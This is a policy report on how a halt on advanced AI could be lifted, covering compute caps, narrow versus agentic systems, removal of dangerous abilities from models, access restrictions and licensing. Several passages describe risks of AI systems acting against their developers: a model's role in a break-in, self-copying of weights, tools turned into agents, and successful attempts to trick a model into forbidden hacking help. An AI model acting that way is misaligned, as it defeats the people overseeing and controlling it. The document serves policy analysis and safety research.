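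OpenAI, by contrast, reopened training first, restarting its largest RL run six days before it released Astra. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, confirms the release date of 3 September. The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI was already training the successor when customers received the model, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It also limited the release, giving Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to people who defend computer systems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had by then begun releasing some models to selected partners first, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

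Later in September the order was reversed. OpenAI said its second pause did not extend to the models customers were already using, so in practice release came first. But 11 days was far too short to show whether revenue or outside research would have weakened the halt.

### Which risks does each order leave open?

The choice depends mainly on where the worst harm is likely to start. Someone who fears criminals with access to strong models has reason to keep release closed longest, while someone who fears the models themselves, or how companies use them, should keep training and internal use closed. The July break-in and OpenAI's September lapse both began inside the laboratory, before release, which is a reason to reopen release first for well-tested models that companies offer through online services. Reopening training first makes most sense when researchers can't answer a specific safety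 question using existing models, with internal use limited to testing and that research. The table assumes that existing models also stay off the market if training reopens first.

| Risk | Release first | Training first, internal use limited to testing | Training first, internal use allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Open, up to the abilities of existing models | Closed | Closed, though staff could misuse a model |
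| Theft of weights | Open for existing models | Open, and the thief may get a model stronger than any on sale | Open, with more people and systems near the weights |
| Accidents before release | Reduced, since only existing models can go through tests | Open | Open, and the model may have access to company systems |
| Faster work on the next model | Partly open, because researchers can use existing models | Partly open, through lessons from each training run | Wide open |
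| Revenue for the next push | Open | Closed, apart from investment | Closed, apart from investment and savings on staff |
| Public ignorance of the strongest models | Small, if companies had already released their best | Grows with each new model | Grows faster |
| Spread that nobody can reverse | Open if companies may publish weights | Open through theft | Open through theft |

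## Can narrow or non-agentic systems be allowed while general ones stay stopped?

Restarting AI development one stage at a time treats a chatbot and a tumour detector alike. Many people would rather restart it by type of system, so that work on medical software and weather models could resume while the most capable general-purpose models stayed stopped. Inspectors would then need a definition of the permitted systems that they can apply in practice and that is hard for companies to get around.

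### What "narrow" and "non-agentic" mean

A narrow system knows about only one domain, and a non-agentic system does not act to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly its behaviour is directed at goals, and what actions it can take. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can be very intelligent but has no way to act on the world.

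Some narrow systems are agentic, and some general systems are not. A program that predicts protein shapes is narrow and non-agentic. A self-driving car is also narrow, but it acts constantly. A chatbot with no tools is general and only answers questions, while a coding agent is general and acts. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would therefore permit the car and stop the chatbot, and a rule that allowed only non-agentic systems would do the reverse.

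Limiting a system's actions can also achieve less than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues note that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. A model that can act only through the internet may therefore still be able to do a lot, even if a company presents it as tightly restricted.

### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest rule limits training computation. A developer can estimate the FLOP before a run starts, and an inspector can apply the limit without understanding the model. But a fixed limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a halt, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today.

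A rule about training data and purpose could allow, for instance, models trained only on medical images. Training data is a fairly good guide to what a model can do, because a model that has never seen computer code will be bad at hacking. Purpose is a much poorer guide, since it is only what the developer intends. A company could truthfully describe a general-purpose model as a medical assistant, because doctors do want a system that can read, write and reason about almost anything.

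Limits based on measured abilities would track the actual danger most closely. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training this way, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. A government could still test finished models to decide which ones people may use, or which may return once a developer has removed something dangerous, but it could not use these tests to decide which models are safe to build.

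The remaining option is to allow systems that only answer questions and forbid those that take actions. A company could comply within a day by disconnecting the model's tools, and could reconnect them just as quickly.

### The MIRI draft: compute limits with exceptions

The draft agreement that MIRI's technical governance team published in November 2025 starts from computation and uses purpose to make exceptions. It sets these limits:

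| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring, using only techniques on an approved list |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed on the same terms as a mid-sized new model |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

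The lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, is meant to leave hobbyists alone. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than some of the strongest models of that year took to train. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set this limit low as a buffer against better algorithms. They also count operations in a way that prevents a company from reducing its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

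Under the draft, an international technical body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general deemed safe, though the United States or China could veto them. An exception might allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for a mid-sized run. The draft separately permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

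The director-general would have no written test for what is safe. That may be sensible in a field that changes this fast, but it means how broad the permitted class is would depend largely on one official and two governments.

Existing models could stay in use whatever their size. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concluded that nobody could stop people from running these models, but that governments could prevent large modifications. They also judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much.

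That judgement is now out of date, since Claude already writes most of the new code at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control its use as well as its training. A government that adopted the draft today would have to decide whether to count the strongest models of 2026 as existing models that anyone may run.

### Two biology models above the line

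A narrow model can be larger than the draft allows. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, generates new proteins. It has 98 billion weights, and its developers put its training computation at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, reads and writes DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Each letter is one token, so at six operations per weight for each token the total is roughly

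6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

ESM3 is 7% over the 10^24 FLOP limit, and Evo 2 used more than twice the limit. Evo 2 took about three-quarters as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, so someone who saw only their FLOP counts could not tell that DeepSeek-V3 can write essays and software while Evo 2 can't hold a conversation.

Under the MIRI draft, biologists could keep using both models. They could also train Evo 2 further, but only with about 5% of the computation used to train it originally. A successor of the same size would need an exception, and its developer would presumably apply for one under medical technology.

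A model trained only on biological data can still be dangerous, so it is not obvious that it should be allowed while general models stay stopped. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford gave Evo models extra training on one family of viruses and used them to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked when the team built them. Those viruses can't infect people, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. But the experiment showed that a narrow model can design a working virus.

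An earlier American rule was stricter about biology for this reason. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 was over the lower threshold by a factor of ten, and Evo 2 by a factor of 22. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

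The executive order set a tighter limit for biology, while the MIRI draft would allow a looser one for medicine. Each makes sense for the danger its drafters had in mind. A DNA model is very unlikely to become a superintelligence, but it might help someone make a pathogen. If a government wanted its halt to prevent both dangers and borrowed the draft's exceptions, it would need a separate rule for biology.

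### What people would build instead

Some researchers instead describe the kind of AI they would like companies to build. The most technical proposal is "Scientist AI", from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the 2025 version, one part of the system produces theories that explain the data, and another part uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The group proposes using the system to help scientists, check the actions of less trustworthy agents, and assist research on how to build smarter AI safely.

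Their diagnosis is that ordinary training gives models goals by accident. Models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and developers then reward them for answers that produce a desired reaction. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a training process meant to avoid both problems:

- Software relabels the training data, so that most text enters as a record that someone made a claim, with its source and date. If a character in a novel begs to stay alive, the model should learn that the author wrote this, and not learn to beg.
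- A model called the Predictor learns from this fixed body of data to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Nothing that happens after someone uses its answers ever feeds back into training, which excludes RL that rewards effects on the world.
- Separate code decides what to do with a prediction, and withholds it if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too far.

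Any ability to act comes from that separate code, which people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic program that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the likely consequences before the program acted.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors would do this, and nothing in the training rewards it. But the assumptions are demanding. The relabelling step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm, and the proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

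Scientist AI has a practical attraction for a partial restart because inspectors could read the training code and check that the data was fixed and that no reward depended on results, even though they can't see a model's goals. But Scientist AI is meant to cover every subject, and its designers expect it to become safer and more accurate as it gets more computing power, which a cap of 10^24 FLOP would withhold. A government that wanted both the cap and Scientist AI would have to grant an exemption, and the exempt project would then hold an unusually powerful general model.

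Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a looser definition. *Keep The Future Human* (2025) would rule out systems that combine high intelligence, high generality and high autonomy until someone can guarantee they are secure. Everything else is "Tool AI" and could continue. The proposal would enforce this by tracking computation, setting hard caps on it, and holding developers strictly liable for systems that come close to the forbidden combination. A self-driving car would pass because it is narrow, and a capable chatbot would pass if it could not act by itself.

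This probably matches what most people would want from a partial restart, since it keeps nearly every product they already use. Aguirre expects Tool AI would still be an enormous industry, with companies making smaller systems better and more specialised instead of simply building bigger ones. But better training methods for small models are close to what Scher and colleagues most want to restrict, because they let anyone build more capable systems under a fixed cap. If companies responded as Aguirre hopes, the cap would have to come down over time.

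Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a society could have very advanced AI without any single all-purpose agent. In his model, "Comprehensive AI Services", each system does a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program, and then stops. Some services develop new ones. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, and Drexler expected self-modifying agents to become less useful in such a world even as they became easier to build.

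A regulator could license each of Drexler's services separately, but that would be harder than it looked in 2019. The services include automated AI research, which is one of the main things a halt would be meant to stop. Companies also now sell many different services that run on the same few general-purpose models. A translator and a program tester may be one model with two sets of instructions, so licensing either would put the whole model back into use.

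### Would tools stay tools?

The best-known objection to all of these proposals is that tools face pressure to become agents. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made this case partly on economic grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. A tool needs a person to approve and carry out its suggestions, and as the tool gets faster, the person becomes the bottleneck. If the model takes a minute to propose each step and a person takes a minute to approve it, removing the person doubles the speed. If the model takes only six seconds, removing the person makes the work 11 times as fast. People who stay in the process also tend to check less and lose the skill to check well, so keeping them may not add much safety.

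Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that takes what it is given. An agent can also decline to act, so it is at least as good as a tool at any task, assuming it has had enough training to know when acting is unhelpful.

This second argument has held up well so far, since much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from RL. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that laboratories are deliberately making models more agentic because customers want it. It also argues that training models to be effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not the developer intends it.

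A more immediate problem is that anyone can turn a good answering system into an agent with a short program. The program prompts the model for the next step toward a goal, carries out that step, gives the model the result and repeats. In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, a developer released Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in such a loop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and an early advocate of tool AI, described a tool as a program that calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent as one that calculates the best action and executes it. If that is the only difference, a programmer can turn a tool into an agent in an afternoon by writing code that executes its answers.

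The model might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, presents a hypothetical in which someone asks a tool for the best plan for reaching a goal with the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2025 paper that someone could use this kind of loop to turn Scientist AI into an agent, and that this could lead to a loss of human control. They would rely on guardrails built from Scientist AI itself, security around the system, and law. They also answer part of Gwern's argument about intelligence. A system that only estimates probabilities can still work out which experiment would be most informative, so a scientist would not need an RL agent for that. But the 2026 paper offers a design and a proof but no results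 from a full-scale system, so it can't yet show that a Predictor would keep up with agents.

Gwern's economic argument is that tools lose to agents in open competition, but a halt would make those agents illegal. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. That seems right, and it suggests that the pressure would lead to evasion and lobbying. Bengio and colleagues hope to reduce the pressure itself, arguing that countries will agree on limits more easily if safer systems can provide most of the benefits.

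Another forum post, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, defends research on tools despite its title. It argues that anyone who can build a well-behaved general AI can probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one, so tools are not the only safe systems that could be converted into dangerous ones. It also quotes Drexler, who wrote that the services model assumes concerns about agents are important. This is a fair defence of studying tools, but it is weaker as a case for exempting them from a halt, because a halt is supposed to keep people from getting what they need to build dangerous agents.

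A protein predictor that is run in a loop to make it act as an agent can still only predict proteins, whereas a general model run the same way can plan a business or a break-in. A ban on agentic use is therefore most useful for general models that companies keep on their own servers, where staff can look for long chains of automated requests and cut them off. Nobody can enforce the ban once the weights are public. Allowing only narrow systems is a sturdier limit, because giving a protein model general knowledge would require very expensive retraining.

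### How much of the benefit needs general models?

If narrow systems are safer to allow, the benefits lost by restarting only them depend on what they can do without general ones. Protein design is a good test, because both kinds of system now do it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) gives the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each target.

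The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023, reported a success rate of 19%. The two experiments were separate, so the comparison is rough, but the general model did not beat a three-year-old specialised one even with specialised help. The general model did better at altering existing proteins. When it redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to their targets, 128 of the 182 new versions still bound.

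Anthropic's Claude has had more success with new designs. Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins in the laboratory, found that 354 of 1,320 Claude designs (26.8%) attached to their targets, and that Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Claude also worked with specialised models, so much of its contribution was choosing the tools, running them and sorting the results, as a skilled operator would.

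At the end of 2026, a restart limited to narrow systems would keep most of what protein design needs. Laboratories would lose the general models that assist them, and human experts would have to do that work more slowly. The loss would be much larger in fields such as software or mathematics, where general models do the work itself and there is no specialised system to fall back on.

Protein design may be moving the same way. On MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs by OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests have yet to confirm the newer result, but if they do, stopping general models will set medicine back more each year, and it will become harder to contain the biological danger by regulating biology models. The lower threshold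 in the 2023 executive order applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a general-purpose model that designs proteins is trained mostly on other data. A government that wanted one rule for both kinds of model would have to test what each model can do.

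## Can a general model return with its dangerous abilities removed?

If a government regulated models by what they can do, a general-purpose model could return once its developer had removed or restricted its dangerous abilities. Removing an ability means changing the weights so that the model can no longer help with, for example, making a biological weapon. Restricting an ability means leaving it in the weights but controlling who can use it, through refusals, filters and checks on customers. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can avoid those restrictions, so only removal could still protect the public in that case.

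Researchers test whether a dangerous ability has been removed by questioning the model about the forbidden subject, then retraining it on that subject to see how quickly the ability comes back. For the questions, many use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each question has four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

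### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying which documents they left out. They compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers on biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

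The team tested the models on 868 WMDP biology questions, after dropping 405 that other models could answer without seeing the question. In a harder test, the models had to rate each answer separately, so they could not compare the answers.

| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
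| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing on the harder test, and they lost almost no general knowledge. With the weaker filter, the model beat chance on multiple-choice questions by about half as much as the unfiltered model did.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. The team admits that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and the retraining used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. They expect an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, because the WMDP data and questions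 cost more than $200,000 to produce. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the filtered model's resistance can largely vanish, so filtering the training data does not guarantee that an ability will stay gone.

Anthropic tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a medium-sized model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of its margin over chance. Its coding, prose and general knowledge did not significantly worsen. The researchers did not test whether retraining could restore the lost ability. They found it surprisingly hard to define harmful text. When they added the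 classifier that did best on artificial test documents to the filter as a second check, the filter's benefit disappeared.

A mostly harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to do anything dangerous. Their largest model trained on the filtered data, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, got slightly worse at biology and was otherwise unaffected. An unfiltered model could have matched it on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. To match a model trained with whole documents removed, an unfiltered model would have needed about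 1/30.

That gap widened as the models grew, so filtering may be better at preventing an ability in larger systems. However, larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover what the filter had kept out, so the ability may also become relatively easier to restore.

Developers can make a removed ability harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on filtered text, but regularly added steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. Restoring its medical ability then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. The result dates from November 2026, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for a model of commercial size.

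### Unlearning after training

Filtering doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, but developers can try unlearning, which means training the model a little further. They adjust its weights to worsen its predictions or scramble its internal activity on text about the forbidden subject, while trying to keep its performance steady on other text. This takes little compute and few examples. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports small-scale arithmetic experiments in which one method left a model with 1.3% accuracy at multiplication and division but 80% at addition and subtraction.

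Researchers published many such methods in 2024, and the early results looked good until others tried retraining the models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the best methods still fail within dozens of steps of hostile retraining, and that the longer-lasting ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning tends to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. The knowledge can even return by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguards they had added after training quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the hazardous knowledge.

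Lee and colleagues trained a model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, then trained it further until its output was almost identical to that of a model trained only on English. An inspector could not have told the two apart just by asking them questions. But when both were then trained on Korean text, the one previously trained on Korean learned it much faster.

### Training a fresh model on a cleaned one

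The same team found a way to make unlearning last. They took a model that had been through unlearning and trained a new one, starting from random weights, to imitate its output. Developers often use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their models. The new model learned the old one's behavior but not the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. In some tests, it relearned the forbidden subject almost as slowly as a model trained on data perfectly filtered to exclude that subject.

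Starting again from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the cleaned model's weights and then repairing the damaged copy by training it to imitate the cleaned model. More noise made the removal last longer but required more computation to repair. The strongest version matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

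Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, using WMDP questions on biology and hacking. The model took longer to relearn both subjects, but it scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, on only 0.015% as much data as Google used to train it.

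### Confining knowledge to parts that can be deleted

A developer could also plan for removal before training begins. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, and arranged for most of what it learned about biology to end up in one place:

1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, the training software adjusted only the reserved part.
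3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.
4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The model was too small for the WMDP benchmark, so the test was how well it predicted biology articles. At the same level of performance on other subjects, the method removed more biology than filtering did, but it took 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach that level. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds as much as Wikipedia had contained. It took just as much after strict filtering, but only 13 million tokens after a standard unlearning method.

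The main advantage over filtering is that this method still works when some labels are wrong. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. Most of what the model learned from that text still went into the reserved part. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

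One training run can therefore produce a complete model for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, and a cleaned one for everyone else. The complete model would need strong protection from theft. These experiments used a simple design, but many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove.

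### The most durable methods need a new training run

A partial restart is difficult because the longest-lasting removal methods require the training that a halt forbids. The hypothetical laboratory's finished model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Filtering the training data would mean training a replacement from scratch, with a similar amount of compute. Damaging and repairing the existing model would take 3–4 × 10^25 FLOP, if the ratio from Lee's small models held at that size. The laboratory also could not delete the parts of the model that hold the dangerous abilities, because it did not reserve any parts for them before training.

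The MIRI draft treaty would allow only a small amount of further training, enough for unlearning but not for removal methods that are harder to undo. A government that wanted the removal to last would have to permit a training run about as large as the one that produced the model. It would also have to monitor the model's other abilities, since a company retraining with better algorithms would probably make the model more capable at everything else.

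### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried removing a dangerous ability at commercial scale in October 2026. It announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, and tried to keep the model's general programming skill.

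Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. A version without the removal of hacking skills scored 90.5%, and the version with it scored 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The removal made the model fail twice as often as it would have otherwise. But hacking ability had risen by 57.5 points between the two generations, and the removal reversed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The model released to the public was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

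Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, offers a likely explanation. The new model seems to have the same base as Kimi K3 and to differ mainly in its later training, with much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, the filter came too late to affect whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The extra RL also made the model a better programmer, and much of hacking is programming. A filter applied before pretraining might have done more, but it would still have had to leave the programming in.

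A condition that the developer must "reduce" a dangerous ability would therefore be too weak. Kimi K3.1 Pro would meet it, but would fail a rule that a returning model must be no better at hacking than the best model in use before the halt. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond anything already available. This is sensible for one company among many, but it permits more hacking ability each time a competitor publishes a stronger model. A government would do better to set a fixed maximum score on a test that the developer does not run, and to make the test harder as models improve. A test on which the unfiltered model already scores 90.5% has little room left to measure the most dangerous attacks.

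Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both numbers. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model in 2025, but Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained that companies reveal very little about such work, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

### What removal cannot reach

Someone can give a model the missing knowledge without retraining it, by including it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding another safeguard after training made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the right documents may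 not need the model. That is a reasonable answer for a weak model, but a strong one could find the documents itself, connect them and explain why an experiment failed, which is the help a novice lacks.

Removal also takes knowledge from people who need it for protection. The list of biology terms in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", because papers about dangerous viruses are often about stopping them. The overlap is larger in computer security, because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help more organisations check their own software, but its filter will have made Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful for those checks.

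Removing dangerous abilities is least useful against a loss of human control. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Part of their reason is that models trained without toxic text have not been reliably safer. The abilities that would let a model escape control or gain power, such as planning, coding and persuasion, fit neither category well. A model learns them from almost all of its training data and develops them further in RL. Removing them would also remove most of what customers pay for.

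Chen and colleagues suggest a more modest step: filtering out papers that describe how AI systems might deceive or sabotage their developers. This could make a model less likely to copy such ideas, with few drawbacks, but a model that is good at planning could still work out some of them without reading the papers. Training can also change how a model uses an ability without removing it. OpenAI's results with Astra suggest this, since Astra is better at hacking than Sol but less likely to attack the systems around it.

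### Restricting access instead

A company that keeps its model's weights private can leave a dangerous ability in the model and restrict its use. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also run separate filters that check each request, and the answer as the model writes it, and cut the answer off if it becomes dangerous. It can also give the full ability only to vetted customers, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

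These measures cost much less than retraining a model, and they let vaccine researchers and network defenders keep using its dangerous abilities. If someone finds a way past a filter, the company can block it the next day and close the account. Refusals alone are unreliable, though. Some of OpenAI's attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking worked, so a criminal who kept trying would probably succeed before long unless the company noticed. Vetting can also fail, because a genuine laboratory can employ a dangerous person or lose control of its password.

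*Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group EleutherAI of its work on filtering training data, says that refusals and input filters are plausible protection only when people use a model through a service that its developer monitors. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters or customer checks and can train away the refusals. A government that let a model return on condition of restricted access would therefore have to forbid publishing its weights and require strong protection against theft.

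Developers can combine the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model and keeping it in a separate database, which the company would connect only for trusted users. The filtered model could still use documents it was given, which is a weakness when the weights are public but would be useful here. Someone who stole only the weights would get a model without the dangerous knowledge, although public papers could fill some of the gaps. Filtering need not weaken refusals either. After Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, the model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often.

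### Which hazards does each approach suit?

Removal is best suited to biological and chemical weapons. The dangerous knowledge is specialised, most people never need it, and a single successful attack could kill so many people that even a partial obstacle is valuable. A government could require filtering for any new model and give restricted access to the full version to researchers who need it. It should be more cautious about letting developers publish weights based on filtering alone, because the largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. Before publication, independent testers should try to restore the ability with as much data and computation as a serious attacker could obtain.

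For hacking, restricting access looks better than removing the ability. The Kimi case suggests that removal does too little while general programming keeps improving, and defenders need the same skills as attackers. A company can give defenders a stronger model first and widen access once they have repaired the worst flaws. The restriction only has to hold until then, but publishing the weights sooner would end the defenders' head start at once.

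Both approaches work less well against fraud and manipulation. No filter could remove the ability to write a persuasive letter without ruining the model's writing in general, and a single fraudulent message can look like ordinary business. A company may still notice one customer sending thousands of them, so monitoring accounts would probably achieve more than refusing individual requests.

Neither approach does much to stop a model from acting against its developer. Removing knowledge of viruses would not stop it from copying its own weights, and vetting customers does not help when the danger comes from the model itself, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. If a government halted development mainly because of an accident like that, it should base the return of general models on containment, monitoring and evidence about how they behave.

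## Could advanced work restart only in licensed companies or one international project?

Containment and monitoring depend on how well an organisation runs them, so governments could also limit who may restart advanced work. A government could license several companies and let them compete under supervision. Alternatively, a group of states could end advanced work at companies and move it into one international project.

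### What a licence would require

Under a disclosure law, a company may train what it likes as long as it publishes its safety plans and reports accidents. Under a testing law, it must also let someone examine the model, but it can usually carry on unless the government steps in. Under a licensing law, restricted work stays stopped until a regulator approves it. If the regulator needs three months to decide whether a training run is safe, the run waits three months. If the regulator could only block runs, the run would continue in the meantime and might finish before the decision.

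Delay matters because many cases will be unclear. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so weak that decisions about blocking models will unavoidably involve contested judgement calls, though he still wants governments to have the power to block them. Licensing doesn't make those calls easier, but it keeps doubtful projects halted while people argue about them.

China already has something close to a licence for release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The rule does not cover training or internal use, both of which a licence to restart advanced work would have to cover.

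The hypothetical laboratory with the half-trained model might name the run, the chips and the total computation in its application. It would also describe how it protects its weights and monitors the model, and which test results would make it stop. Licences could require every company to give outside evaluators the near-employee access that Anthropic already allows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in some banks. A regulator could also issue separate licences for training, internal use and release, so that a company could lose one without losing the others.

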